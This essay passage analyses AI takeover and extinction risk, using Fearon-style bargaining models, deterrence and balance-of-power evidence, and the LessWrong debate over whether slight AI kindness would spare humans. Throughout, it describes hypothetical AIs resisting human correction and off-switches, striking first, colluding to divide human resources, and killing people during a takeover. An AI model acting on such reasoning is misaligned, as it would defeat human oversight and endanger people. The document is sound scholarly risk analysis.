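Mohseni's model cannot determine whether people would survive. If θ = 1, α = 0 and people cannot harm the AI, there is no bargain and humans get their disagreement payoff, (1 − δ) × 0.63. With δ = 0.9, they would have a tenth of what they had before AI, and many might still be alive. Extinction corresponds to a δ of 1 or very close to it. But δ is an input to the model, so any prediction of extinction has to come from evidence about what the AI would do with land, energy and the climate.

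### Barnett's objection

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. If people want only a comfortable life, providing it takes few resources, and an AI whose goal has a limit would gain little by taking what they have. Barnett proposes giving AI agents legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly and have less reason to deceive humans.

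Humans have been cruel to people and animals because they needed something from them. Spain forced Indigenous Andeans to work in the silver mines at Potosí because it needed labor, and egg producers crowd chickens into cages because they need eggs. An AI that needed nothing from people would have no reason to enslave them or keep them as livestock.

Mohseni accepts part of the objection. If an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything people have, then δ is zero and humans keep their pre-AI baseline, though the relationship no longer benefits both sides. People become worse off when the AI wants the same resources they do, as the settlers in Tasmania wanted Aboriginal land. An AI with an insatiable goal will want those resources.

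Mohseni's other reply applies even to an AI whose goal has a limit. People may value the ability to correct an AI as well as what they consume. Let c be the weight they put on that control, ρ the chance that full control leads them to correct the AI, and g the value of the goal that correction would cost it. If no amount of consumption could make up for losing all control, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power leaves humans better off than before only if

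α ≥ ρg / (ρg + c)

With g = 1 and c = 0.5, the AI needs an α of about 0.17 if ρ is 0.1, and 0.5 if ρ is 0.5. The better human oversight works, the more the AI has to care about people before it will accept being overseen.

This shows that people could lose something they value to an AI that had no use for their land, but not that they would die. Barnett's objection is therefore a good one against predictions that AIs with modest goals would cause extinction, as long as those AIs don't regard people as a threat. It is much weaker if the AI's goal is insatiable.

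Rights to own property and make contracts might work well for AIs that still gain from trading with humans. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein defend such rights on that basis. But Mohseni notes that they leave out the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans". Such an AI could break a contract and lose only the chance of further trade, which would be worth nothing to it.

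## Whether a large gap in capability removes the balance of power

An AI that needed nothing from humans might still leave them alone if it stood to lose too much by attacking them. States that distrust one another often stay at peace because each is strong enough to make an attack too risky. Premise 3 is that humans could not deter an advanced AI in this way.

### Fearon's bargaining model

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon starts from a puzzle. War is expensive, so whatever division of land or money a war would produce, both sides would do better to agree on it beforehand. He imagines two people who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Alternatively, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth

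0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30

to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

The same reasoning applies to humans and an AI. Let everything that both sides want add up to 1. If they fight, the AI wins it all with probability p, and the war costs the AI c_A and humans c_H. The AI can expect p − c_A from a war, and humans can expect 1 − p − c_H. Both sides therefore prefer a peaceful deal that gives humans a share h when

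1 − p − c_H < h < 1 − p + c_A

with zero as the lower limit if the left-hand side is negative.

Suppose the two sides are equally strong, so p = 0.5, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. Humans then get between 0.4 and 0.6 of the total in any peaceful deal. If the AI demanded 0.7, leaving humans 0.3, they would do better to fight, so an AI that wanted to avoid war would demand less.

Now suppose that the AI would almost certainly win, with p = 0.99, and that a war would cost it only 0.001 but would still cost humans 0.1. The lower limit is zero and the upper limit is

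1 − 0.99 + 0.001 = 0.011

so humans get at most 1.1 per cent. If they need 5 per cent to survive, no deal that the AI would accept keeps them alive. Avoiding war is then not enough to avoid extinction.

A peaceful deal exists whether or not the two sides are equal, but equality gives each side a tolerable share of it. Humans would lose that protection as p approached 1 and c_A approached zero.

Humans who understood the lopsided offer would probably reject it, because if every share below 5 per cent means death, a 1 per cent chance of victory is better than a certain 1.1 per cent share. Fearon assumes instead that each side would rather have a certain half than an even chance of all or nothing, and he compares a leader with the opposite preference to a compulsive gambler. Humans would fight and almost certainly lose. They might stay at peace only if they didn't realise what they were giving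 up, or gave it up in steps too small to fight over.

The 5 per cent figure is only an illustration. A few thousand people could live on much less, so even a very bad deal might leave some alive. However, the model also assumes that the sides can divide what they want in any proportion. Fearon thinks this is usually realistic, because states can trade one issue against another or pay each other. An AI and humans could divide land this way but not the climate, and a small share of the land would be useless to people if the AI's machines made the whole planet too hot.

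In the model, each side's cost of war is relative to what it stands to gain. An AI with little use for more resources would therefore have a high c_A, even if war would barely damage it. It might leave humans a generous share despite being sure of winning. The lopsided case describes an AI that is both much stronger than humans and strongly wants their resources.

### Disagreement about who would win

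If there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war, we need to explain why wars happen. Fearon gives two main reasons why rational states might still fight: they may disagree about their chances of winning and have reasons to bluff, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Goldstein (2025) argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that both problems would be unusually severe between humans and AIs that have conflicting goals, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. The AIs wouldn't need their own government, since scattered AIs could fight a guerrilla war inside a human state.

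In the $100 example, if both people are certain they will win, each values fighting at $80 and no split can satisfy them both. More generally, no deal is possible when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than

1 + c_A + c_H

With costs of 0.1 each, it would be enough for the AI to put its chance of winning at 70 per cent while humans put theirs at 60 per cent.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect humans and AIs to disagree about who would win a war. Nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. There has never been a war between humans and AI to learn from, and weapons that kill people may do nothing to software. Humans and AIs may also analyse the same evidence differently. He adds that many people may assume AIs will always be docile, and so feel certain of winning.

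The two sides could tell each other how strong they are, but they would have reasons not to. Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced this, and explaining the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work. An AI that had found a way into a country's computer systems would have the same problem, because proving it had access would let people fix the flaw.

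Uncertainty also gives cautious parties a reason to avoid war. Fearon notes that a dislike of risk widens the range of deals both sides prefer to fighting. Goldstein's list is therefore good evidence that humans and AIs could misjudge each other, but we can't infer from it how often this would lead to war.

### Deals that neither side can trust

A deal can also fail because one side is growing stronger. Suppose there are two periods, each with resources worth 1, and that a war in the first decides who owns everything in both. The AI would win 30 per cent of the time now but 95 per cent of the time later, and a war costs each side 0.1. For humans, fighting now is worth

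0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3

If humans keep the peace, the AI could give them everything in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period it would concede at most 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, so peace is worth at most 1.15 to them. They would do better to attack now, whatever the AI offered.

Both sides would prefer a permanent 70–30 split in humans' favour to fighting, because it would give humans 1.4 instead of 1.3 and the AI 0.6 instead of 0.5. But once the AI was stronger, nothing would make it keep its promise. Mohseni argues that a device to enforce such a promise would have to bind an AI that might later be clever enough to get around it, and that people should build the device while they can still halt the AI's development.

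Goldstein expects AI to gain power through more computing resources and data, abilities that appear suddenly, and self-improvement. Sudden gains are more dangerous than gradual ones because they leave less time to adjust a deal. He cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a case of a state acting before a rival could become stronger.

Some deals between people and an AI would change which side was stronger. An AI that agreed to let people install an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute, as would people who agreed to let the AI improve itself. Goldstein thinks compromise on such questions is unusually difficult because even a limited concession changes the terms of the next bargain.

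The advantage of striking first can have a similar effect. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose an AI would win 80 per cent of the time if it struck first and 30 per cent if humans did, and that fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 10 per cent of what is at stake. To refrain from attacking, the AI would need a share of at least 70 per cent and humans would need at least 60 per cent, so no division could satisfy both. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages between states are often this large. They might be larger with AI, since people could try to switch off every copy at once, and an AI could try to spread before they did.

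Once a war had begun, there might be little to keep it limited. Human enemies can sometimes spare each other's cities or avoid poison gas, because each has something similar to protect. Goldstein points out that an AI may have no civilians or cities, that its data centres may stand in the middle of human ones, and that it would have nothing to fear from a biological weapon. He represents the choice as a game:

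| | Other side fights a total war | Other side fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **You fight a total war** | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **You fight a limited war** | 0 | 0.4 |

The numbers are your payoffs. Limiting the war is the better choice only if you think the other side is at least 50 per cent likely to limit it too. Without familiar boundaries to rely on, both sides may be less confident than that.

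This part of Goldstein's argument bears most directly on extinction, because it explains how a war over something limited could escalate until the AI used a pathogen. The rest is about whether a war would start, and most wars leave survivors. He sets aside AIs that are dramatically stronger than humans, because models of strategic conflict don't apply when one side is that much stronger, as when people step on anthills. If an AI became that strong, both sides would largely agree on who would win, and the AI would have little more power to gain. War might then become less likely, but humans would be in the lopsided case.

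### Rights for AIs

Goldstein suggests several ways to make war less likely, including better tests of what AIs can do, limits on how quickly they improve, and a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, he and Peter Salib propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property. An AI with no rights has little to lose by turning on humans, who could switch it off or take what it has earned at any time. If it could keep its earnings and enforce its contracts, it could trade with people repeatedly, and a war would end that trade.

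Suppose that attacking humans would bring an AI a single gain worth 10 units, while trade with them is worth 1 unit a year. If the AI discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, trade is worth about

1 / 0.05 = 20

so it does better to keep the peace. If its robots improve until trade is worth only 0.3 units a year, the total falls to 6 and attack becomes the better choice.

The proposal could therefore help a great deal during the period that worries Goldstein most, when humans and AIs are similar in strength and each can still use what the other produces. It would have to be in place before the value of trade falls too far. As Mohseni notes, Salib and Goldstein leave out the most capable AIs, which might risk nothing by attacking people. Property rights would also leave an AI free to outbid people for farmland.

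### Whether a balance of power keeps the peace

Evidence from wars between states is mixed on the old idea that equality restrains aggression. One school holds that a balance of power keeps the peace because it limits what anyone can demand. Another holds that a clear imbalance keeps the peace because the stronger side "need not fight at all to get what it wants", in the words of the political scientist A. F. K. Organski. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) lists studies that support each view and others that find no significant relation. One of these studies found that a balance was more peaceful in the nineteenth century and an imbalance in the twentieth.

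In *Dangerous Dyads*, Bremer (1992) compared pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and found that war was less likely when one was overwhelmingly stronger. This difference in strength was only the fifth most important of the six conditions he ranked. Whether the two states were neighbours mattered most, followed by whether they were allies.

Later work makes the pattern less clear. Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, agrees that unequal pairs appear less prone to conflict, but finds that large and powerful countries get into more conflicts overall. If one country becomes stronger while the other stays the same, the risk of conflict therefore rises, even though the pair is more unequal. Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, finds that states' relative strength changes little after they form, and that the link between equality and military disputes disappears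 once he accounts for the conditions in which they formed. He also finds no link between equality and wars from 1816 to 2001. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reports that researchers still have not reached a consensus.

These studies give little support to the idea that rough equality would be enough to keep humans and AI at peace. They also give little support to the hope that a large gap would make humans safe, because they count wars and not what the weaker side gave up to avoid them. In June 1940 the Soviet Union occupied Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, whose governments did not order their armies to resist, and it annexed all three in August. The standard list of wars between states omits these conquests because it includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

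Powell explains why the evidence might be so mixed. As a state grows weaker, it becomes more willing to accept any particular demand, but its rival also demands more. In his model, the risk of war depends on how well the distribution of power matches the distribution of benefits. If a state already has about what it could win by fighting, it has no reason to fight, whether it is strong or weak. The risk rises when a state could win much more than it has. Similarly, *Power, territory, and interstate conflict* reports that when the weaker of two states holds land that both claim, conflict becomes more likely as the other state grows stronger.

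This is a worrying result for a world in which humans own almost everything and AI is becoming more capable. In Powell's model, a side prefers war to the present arrangement when

p − c > q

where q is the share it already has and c is what the war would cost it. If an AI had 2 per cent of the world's resources and a war would cost it 10 per cent, it would prefer war as soon as its chance of winning passed 12 per cent. Humans could prevent the war by giving it more, and in the model they would always do so if each side knew how much fighting would cost the other. War becomes possible when they have to guess. But each concession would also leave humans with less, and if the AI's chance of winning kept rising, the concessions would eventually reach what people needed to live.

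### Wars that the weaker side won

The much weaker side in a conflict sometimes wins. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined conflicts from 1800 to 1998 in which one side had at least five times the power of the other. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), he reports that the weaker side won about 29 per cent of them, and 55 per cent of those that began after 1950. It won 63 per cent of the time when the two sides fought in different ways, for example when guerrillas avoided battle with a conventional army, and 24 per cent when both sides took the same approach.

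This is evidence against the assumption that greater strength guarantees victory, and a reason to be cautious about a figure like p = 0.99. But most of these victories depended on the stronger side giving up. The United States left Vietnam because Americans no longer thought the war was worth fighting, and they could go home and live much as before. An AI would have no voters to tire of a war, and it could not withdraw to safety if people threatened its survival.

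Guerrillas also rely on the stronger side's reluctance to kill the civilians who hide and feed them. Arreguín-Toft counts deliberate attacks on civilians as a strategy that can defeat a guerrilla campaign. An AI that gave human life no weight would have no moral objection to such attacks. A fivefold advantage is also modest. Guerrillas and the armies they fight have the same kind of mind, so each can work out what the other is likely to do next. Humans may not be able to predict an AI that plans better and faster than they can.

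### The imbalance-of-power hypothesis

Chimpanzees offer a different kind of evidence, because they cannot negotiate over land or surrender it. Each community defends a territory, but its members travel in parties whose size changes from hour to hour, so a large party sometimes meets a lone chimpanzee from a neighbouring community. According to the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, which the primatologist Richard Wrangham helped develop, chimpanzees kill members of other communities when they outnumber their victims so heavily that attacking carries little risk. The killers benefit because their rivals become weaker and may lose territory.

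Michael Wilson and colleagues gathered records from 18 chimpanzee communities for *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies than human impacts* (2014). They counted 152 killings: 58 observed, 41 inferred from evidence such as wounds, and 53 suspected. About two-thirds were attacks on members of other communities. Attackers typically outnumbered their victims by eight to one. Killings were more common where there were more males and where chimpanzees lived at higher densities, and human disturbance did little to explain them. In four communities of bonobos, which live in larger and more stable parties, the researchers counted one suspected killing.

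An earlier experiment in Uganda suggests that chimpanzees take the odds into account. Researchers played the recorded call of a male stranger to parties of different sizes. Parties with three or more males usually called back loudly and approached the loudspeaker together, while those with fewer males usually stayed quiet and were less likely to approach. In 2023 Sylvain Lemoine and colleagues reported that chimpanzees in the Taï Forest of Ivory Coast climb hills near their borders and rest quietly, apparently to listen for neighbours. They were then more likely to advance if the neighbours were far away.

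Chimpanzees can benefit greatly from killing their neighbours. The Ngogo community in Uganda killed many of its neighbours and in 2009 expanded its territory by about a fifth by taking over land. Brian Wood and colleagues reported in 2025 that Ngogo females had more than twice as many babies in the three years after the expansion as in the previous three, and that fewer of the infants died. At Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, every adult male of the small Kahama community died or disappeared, several after attacks that researchers saw. The males of a larger community were responsible and took over much of the land.

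Chimpanzees are hostile to strangers, and attackers often go on beating a victim long after he has stopped resisting. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence about the motives of an AI, but it is better evidence about how the risk of injury affects whether an animal kills. An animal that would face serious injury in an even fight will kill when the risk is low enough, and chimpanzees of similar strength can end up in very unequal fights merely because one is alone.

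### How asymmetry can make war rarer and attack cheaper

The findings about states and chimpanzees are compatible. In both cases, the imbalance makes an attack less dangerous for the stronger side. But a weak state can avoid a war by giving way, which probably explains at least some of the peace between unequal states. A lone chimpanzee has nothing to offer the group that finds him, because his attackers benefit from his death.

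Like the weak state, humans could talk to an AI and make concessions. This would help if the AI wanted something they could live without, such as control of the data centres, but not if it wanted most of the land and sunlight, because giving those up would kill them as surely as losing a war.

The low number of wars between unequal states is some of the most reassuring evidence about them, but it also depends on what the stronger states wanted. A conqueror usually wants taxes, obedience or territory, and needs living people to supply the first two. An AI with robots might not need people, so we can't infer from the low number of wars how many people would survive its rule.

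### Deterrence by a much weaker side

Equality is not necessary for deterrence. In the lopsided case, where humans need 5 per cent of the resources and have a 1 per cent chance of winning, the AI prefers a deal that keeps them alive if

1 − 0.99 + c_A > 0.05

or c_A > 0.04. Humans would not have to be able to defeat the AI. They would only have to be able to destroy a twenty-fifth of what was at stake. North Korea is far weaker than the United States, but a few nuclear weapons would make an attack on it extremely costly.

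At first humans would have plenty of ways to do that much damage. They could cut the power to data centres, bomb chip factories, or destroy the cables that connect an AI's copies. These threats would restrain the AI only if it knew about them, could not disable the weapons beforehand, and believed that people would use them. If humans could do damage worth 0.2 but the AI thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that they would, the expected damage would be 0.02, half of what they needed.

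The AI might have good reason to doubt that people would destroy power stations, because doing so would kill people too. States sometimes deal with such doubts by fighting a war they expect to lose. Fearon suggests that small nations such as Finland have done this to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. But such a reputation is useful only for deterring later attacks, and there might not be any after a war with an advanced AI.

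Deterrence works much better against a sudden attack than against slow expansion. Few governments would black out their own cities because an AI had bought another thousand hectares of farmland or the planet had warmed by another tenth of a degree. By the time the danger was obvious, the AI might have its own power stations and factories in places humans couldn't reach. Deterrence also weakens as the AI's economy grows, because the same damage becomes a smaller fraction of what the AI can produce, as Mohseni shows.

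Premise 3 is therefore doubtful for any AI that still depends on equipment within human reach, even if it is much more capable than people in other ways. The premise becomes plausible once the AI has spread its equipment widely enough, or can defend it well enough, that humans could no longer do the AI serious harm.

### Several AIs checking one another

Even if humans became too weak to restrain an AI, other AIs might still be able to. An AI that attacked people would use up resources and reveal its plans, and a rival could take advantage of both. Rivals might also warn people about each other. An AI that had to guard against several competitors might find it safer to obey the law.

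Goldstein suggests building AIs with many different designs so that they have trouble coordinating. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which one man with six bullets holds off a mob of twenty because nobody wants to be among the first to charge. If the twenty could coordinate, they would overpower him. The agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated better than such a mob, but they were copies of only a few models from one company and had similar tasks.

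The more serious difficulty is that AIs could restrain one another without protecting humans. In the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria each wanted to keep the others from becoming too strong. They divided Poland among themselves in stages between 1772 and 1795, until no Polish state was left. The balance of power among the three had given each a reason to demand a share, and it survived the partitions.

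The same could happen with three AIs of equal strength. If each has 30 per cent of the world's resources and humans have 10 per cent, an AI that took the whole human share would gain on its rivals, so they would have a reason to stop it. But if the three split the human share equally, their relative strength would not change and none would have a reason to object. AIs that could inspect one another's code might make a binding agreement of this kind, which humans could not join.

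A balance among stronger powers sometimes protects a weak one. Siam kept its independence in the nineteenth century partly because Britain and France wanted a buffer between their colonies. Humans might benefit similarly if they held something that every AI wanted to keep its rivals from getting, and if the AIs could not agree on how to divide it. This protection would be fragile. It would end if one AI defeated the others, and a war between them could kill people who had no part in it.

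Humans would be much safer if at least one of the powerful AIs cared about them and stayed strong enough to defend them. Mohseni finds that one well-aligned AI is not enough to keep people's living standards above their pre-AI level if rivals that give humans nothing grow faster.

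## Whether slight concern for humans would be enough

An AI strong enough to ignore human threats might still let people live if it cared about them slightly. According to premise 4, either it would not care even that much or slight concern would not stop it from causing human extinction. The more the AI would lose by sparing people, the more it would have to care about them to do so.

### What sparing humans would cost

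Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, guessed in a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing humans would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources. Most of the gain would come from expanding faster. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and he thinks that keeping the Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, also thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. He thinks the AI would lose more from this delay than from the resources people used.

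Suppose that the AI wants to settle as many galaxies as it can. Because space is expanding, a probe that left today at almost the speed of light could only ever reach galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. Each year of waiting shortens that distance by about one light year. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so the share of reachable space that the AI loses in a year is about

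3 / (16.5 × 10^9) ≈ 1.8 × 10^−10

or one part in 5.5 billion. A month's delay costs it one part in 66 billion, and it could wait more than five years before losing a billionth of the total.

Supplying people with energy would take even less of an AI's resources. Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would sustain eight billion people. Crops turn at best about 1 per cent of sunlight into food, but even a hundred times as much power is less than a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. According to another comment under Soares's post, several AI guards for every person would also use little energy compared with the rest of the AI's economy.

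An AI that wanted to use even fewer resources could keep people alive without keeping the Earth as it is. Greenblatt suggests that it might boil the oceans after moving everyone into shelters, or scan people's brains and run them as computer programs. He estimates that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and that keeping only the scanned minds would take perhaps a trillionth. Slight concern might therefore prevent extinction but leave people with no say over where or how they lived.

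### Why a low price is not enough

Yudkowsky accepts that an AI would have to give up very little to spare people, but denies that this makes them safe. He compares asking an AI to leave a gap in its solar collectors for the Earth's tiny share of sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he has no reason to pay. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random $77 items, he could buy only about two billion, and any particular $77 item would probably not be among them.

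This leaves open whether the AI would want to spare us, which Christiano and Greenblatt are arguing about. Greenblatt agrees that an AI with all the power and no motive or outside incentive to keep people alive would end up killing them. Christiano argues that, with so little at stake, a tiny preference for sparing people would be enough. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods they may doubt exist.

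### Two kinds of slight concern

An AI might be willing to give up a fixed share of its resources to keep people alive, as someone might give a thousandth of her income to charity however rich she becomes. Or it might put a fixed value on human survival and compare that with what else it could do with the same resources. Greenblatt has the first kind of concern in mind, in which case being willing to give up a billionth would be more than enough. With the second kind, people become less safe as the AI's opportunities grow, because one part in 66 billion of the reachable universe is still an enormous amount.

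In a comment under the Redwood Research notes, a reader imagines an AI that loses one unit of value for each human it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it can use. For this AI, killing eight billion people is as bad as losing eight million stars, so it would readily give up the whole solar system to avoid killing them. But suppose there are roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies with 100 billion stars each. The AI would then lose 360 billion stars for every year it waited, or eight million in about 12 minutes, so it would not accept a month's delay to spare humanity.

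People have some preferences that compete with one another and others that limit what they will do to reach their goals. Someone who ranks a composer eleventh may never listen to his music, because there is always something by the other ten to hear. The same person may refuse to kill a stranger for any sum of money, however little she enjoys the stranger's company. One comment under *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that training on human culture could give AIs a similar respect for the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would leave existing humans alone, though it would have no wish to create humans if there were none.

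An AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would lack this restraint, because it would have no reason to favour existing people over something it liked slightly better. Greenblatt's argument therefore requires an AI that cares about what it does along the way, or one that reserves a share of its resources for people no matter how much else it could do with that share.

### When slight concern would fail

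Even concern of the right kind might not prevent deaths from industrial expansion. Greenblatt first considers an impatient AI. If it discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, a month's delay would make it lose nearly 1 per cent of everything it values, hundreds of millions of times more than it would lose from the galaxies that the delay puts out of reach. He adds that an impatient AI is more likely to accept a deal with humans and less likely to attempt a takeover, since much of what it wanted would have lost its value by the time it won.

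An AI with competitors could also lose a lot from a short delay. Suppose two equally strong AIs each double their output every month, and one pauses for a month to build shelters. Its share of their combined output falls from a half to a third. An AI that would give up only a billionth of its resources for people would not pause unless its rival agreed to pause too.

In *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, a 2024 discussion that reprints much of the debate between Christiano and Soares, Eli Tyre argues that competition would also gradually remove concern for humans from the population of AIs, much as selection can in Mohseni's model. How quickly this happens depends on how much caring slows an AI's growth. If the reduction were one part in a million per generation, the relative share of caring AIs would take about 690,000 generations to halve. Greenblatt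 replies that a caring AI could also put its own growth first until it was secure. He concedes that this would not work in an all-out race where people needed huge shelters to survive, but he expects AIs to reach an agreement before such a race began.

An AI might also fail to act on such a small priority. Someone who would step around a beetle if she saw it may still crush one because she doesn't look for beetles as she walks. Greenblatt thinks this kind of neglect is plausible but unlikely. Humans are also much harder to overlook than a beetle, since there are eight billion of them and they can speak.

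Slight concern for humans gives less protection while an AI is still trying to take control. If killing a billion people raised its chance of winning by one percentage point, its expected gain would be a hundredth of everything it hoped to win. That is ten million times what the AI would give up to save them if it cared enough to sacrifice only a billionth of its winnings. Slight concern would also do little to restrain an AI that had a stronger wish to kill people or change them. Greenblatt thinks that in both cases people would need to be among the AI's main priorities to be protected.

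### Estimates of how many people would die

Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI which has taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85 per cent. He puts the chance that such a motive would not be enough at about 20 per cent, so people are safe from industrial expansion with a probability of

0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

or roughly 70 per cent. He then improves the odds a little. There is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources for people, which would overcome most of the obstacles, and some AIs may not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

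If industrial expansion does not cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of humanity on average. A wish to kill people, or to change them so drastically that it amounts to killing them, adds an 8 per cent chance of many deaths. Both also add a little to the risk of extinction, which brings his total to about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases about 35 per cent of people die, so the expected share of humanity killed is

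0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

The 85 per cent figure matters most, and only part of it comes from the AI's own concern for humans. Greenblatt thinks there is roughly a 50 per cent chance that an AI would be slightly kind of its own accord. Much of the rest comes from the possibility that someone else would reward the AI for sparing us. The AI might one day meet aliens who cared about people and would offer it something in return for keeping them alive. More speculatively, a civilisation that had kept control of its own AIs might run simulations in which other AIs wrongly believed they had taken over, and reward those that treated their makers well. An AI that could not rule out being in such a simulation might spare people just in case.

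The reader who imagined trading lives for stars puts the chance of even slight caring at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, including 1 per cent for the AI's own preferences and 5 to 10 per cent for trade with aliens. With that figure, Greenblatt's calculation would put the risk of extinction from industrial expansion at well over half, instead of 15 per cent. Neither figure is based on measurement. The part that depends on aliens is especially hard to judge, because nobody knows whether aliens exist or would want to buy humans from the AI.

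Levin's estimates are more polarised. Across all futures, with or without an AI takeover, he sees a 63 per cent chance that AI kills fewer than 1 per cent of people, a 29 per cent chance of extinction or a tiny group of survivors living like animals in a zoo, and an 8 per cent chance of anything in between. His figures for deaths after a takeover are much higher than Greenblatt's.

| If AI takes over | What the figure measures | Estimate |
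|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Chance that billions of people die | about 50% |
| Greenblatt | Expected share of humanity killed | about 50% |
| Greenblatt | Chance that everyone dies | about 25% |
| Levin | Expected share of humanity killed | about 89% |

Levin compares AI takeovers with airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle kill only some of the passengers. He thinks an AI would similarly either be too weak or too well aligned to kill many people, or be able to kill everyone many times over. The comparison leaves out the AI's reasons for killing. An AI might kill a billion people to win a war and then have no reason to kill the rest.

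Levin's better point is that defences such as hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths down until they fail, and then deaths can rise steeply. This makes very high death tolls more likely, but it is weaker evidence for extinction, because people in the most remote places depend on those systems least.

All these figures are personal judgements, and they can change quickly. One participant in the thread under *But why would the AI kill us?* first gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and later lowered it to 20 per cent. Greenblatt's figures also depend on what he counts as death. He includes people the AI alters beyond recognition without their consent, but excludes those who agree to become computer programs. He counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover.

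### What an AI might do to people it cared about

Soares accepts that an AI could well end up caring slightly about something like humans, but he doubts that it would care in a way that kept humans alive and recognisable. If the AI enjoyed having humans around, it might enjoy a redesigned version more, and use their atoms to build that instead. An AI that liked praise might replace people with simple simulations that praised it constantly.

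Christiano answers that this is the wrong kind of caring, because he uses "kindness" to mean respect for the wishes of whatever weaker beings exist. People show it when they care a little about what a cow wants as well as how cows look. Someone who is kind in this sense would stop and try something else if the creatures they were trying to help hated it. People would certainly object to being killed and replaced, and an AI could easily find that out.

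Soares replies in the 2024 discussion that even respecting people's wishes is hard. An AI might grant people whatever they asked for, and only the most careful would ask for things that left them alive and well. Someone who accepted one improvement after another could become something that would have horrified her at the start. It is also unclear what it would mean to satisfy a baby's preferences, or whether the AI should let the baby grow up.

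These are good reasons to expect that a slightly caring AI would treat people badly, but weaker reasons to expect extinction. A person who makes foolish wishes may still live a long time, and most wishes people would make include staying alive. Soares partly conceded this during the exchange. He moved somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might warp existing people instead of killing them, and gave that outcome a probability of at least one in a thousand. He had not tried to work out how confident he was that people would simply die, and was unsure whether his confidence would exceed 90 per cent.

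Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the debate took place, thinks that an AI's idea of kindness would change as the AI learned more. He compares this to how many people stopped caring about the gods of the sky and the spirits that made crops grow. They came to think that "gods" was a poor description of anything real, but they did not become cruel to the gods. An AI might similarly decide that it made little sense to be kind to the particular people alive today when it could create other beings instead. Greenblatt objects that, by this reasoning, humans who thought for long enough would also choose to end humanity and use the resources for something else, which he finds implausible.

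Habryka's comparison shows that concern can disappear without anyone rejecting it. But the believers lost interest in the gods because they came to doubt that the gods existed, and an AI would not doubt that people exist. To lose concern for people, it would have to conclude that their existence gave them no special claim to it, a view that some philosophers hold but most people don't.

People have also learned to treat one another better partly because those they treated badly could complain, resist or leave. Another contributor to the discussion, Thane Ruthenis, argues that this pressure was essential, and that a medieval king with unlimited power would probably have made even the people he loved miserable. After a takeover, nobody could put similar pressure on the AI. If it misunderstood what people needed, it would find and correct the mistake only if it wanted to.

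### Whether training would make an AI care

Christiano's case for slight kindness begins with humans. He thinks we would collectively spend well over a millionth of our resources on the wishes of weaker creatures, including those that can do nothing for us in return. Conservation is one example, although it came too late for many species. Humans are only one kind of mind, but we have no other of comparable ability to study. Christiano takes Soares and Yudkowsky to be 90 per cent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources this way, and given the human example, he finds that confidence strange.

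Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a long list of accidents. Our ancestors traded favours, lived among relatives, and used empathy to predict what others would do, and he thinks AIs are very unlikely to have a similar history. Christiano counters that if ten unrelated causes each made humans a little kinder, kindness does not depend on any one of them, and AIs may become kind for other reasons. Language models learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind. Developers also reward them for behaving kindly, and they benefit from being nice to humans throughout training.

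In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares claims that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, if the concern had to survive as the AI became more capable and thought about its own values. The reason given in *Niceness is unnatural* is that human niceness has many details that could easily have turned out differently, and a very different mind would fill them in differently. The AI's version might resemble niceness in ordinary situations but diverge from it once the AI had great power, much as power corrupts people, though perhaps in a way that nobody had thought to guard against.

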